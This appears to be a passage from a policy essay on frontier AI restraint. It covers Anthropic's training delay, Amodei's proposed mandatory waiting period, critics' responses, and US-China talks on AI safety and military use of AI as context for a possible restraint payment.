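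On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training of its next model from November to January. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. He might extend it, but he presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop for its own reasons, but not that it would stay paused if a competitor pulled ahead. Each company chose when to start and when to resume. Amodei thinks voluntary action is not enough. He wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. The law would also let regulators block dangerous training.

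OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each step. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. By early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Without a new law, competitors that agreed to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel.

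Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The answer affects what a payment would have to cover. If Amodei fears only that China would get ahead, a verified freeze on both sides would remove most of his objection. If he would oppose even a universal pause because it would delay medicines and growth, a fund would also have to compensate for that delay.

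The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit anything a restraint payment could cover. In September they announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They could not agree on a name for the subject, which the White House called "super intelligence" and China's State Council called AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release.

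Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

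The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would restrict how armies use AI, but not how capable it becomes.

The United States and China already exchange one kind of restraint for another. As part of easing their trade conflict, China suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, though the suspension was due to expire in late November. China also threatened countermeasures over the new American chip rule. If the two governments agreed to limit AI training, they would be more likely to offer each other concessions like that suspension than cash. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
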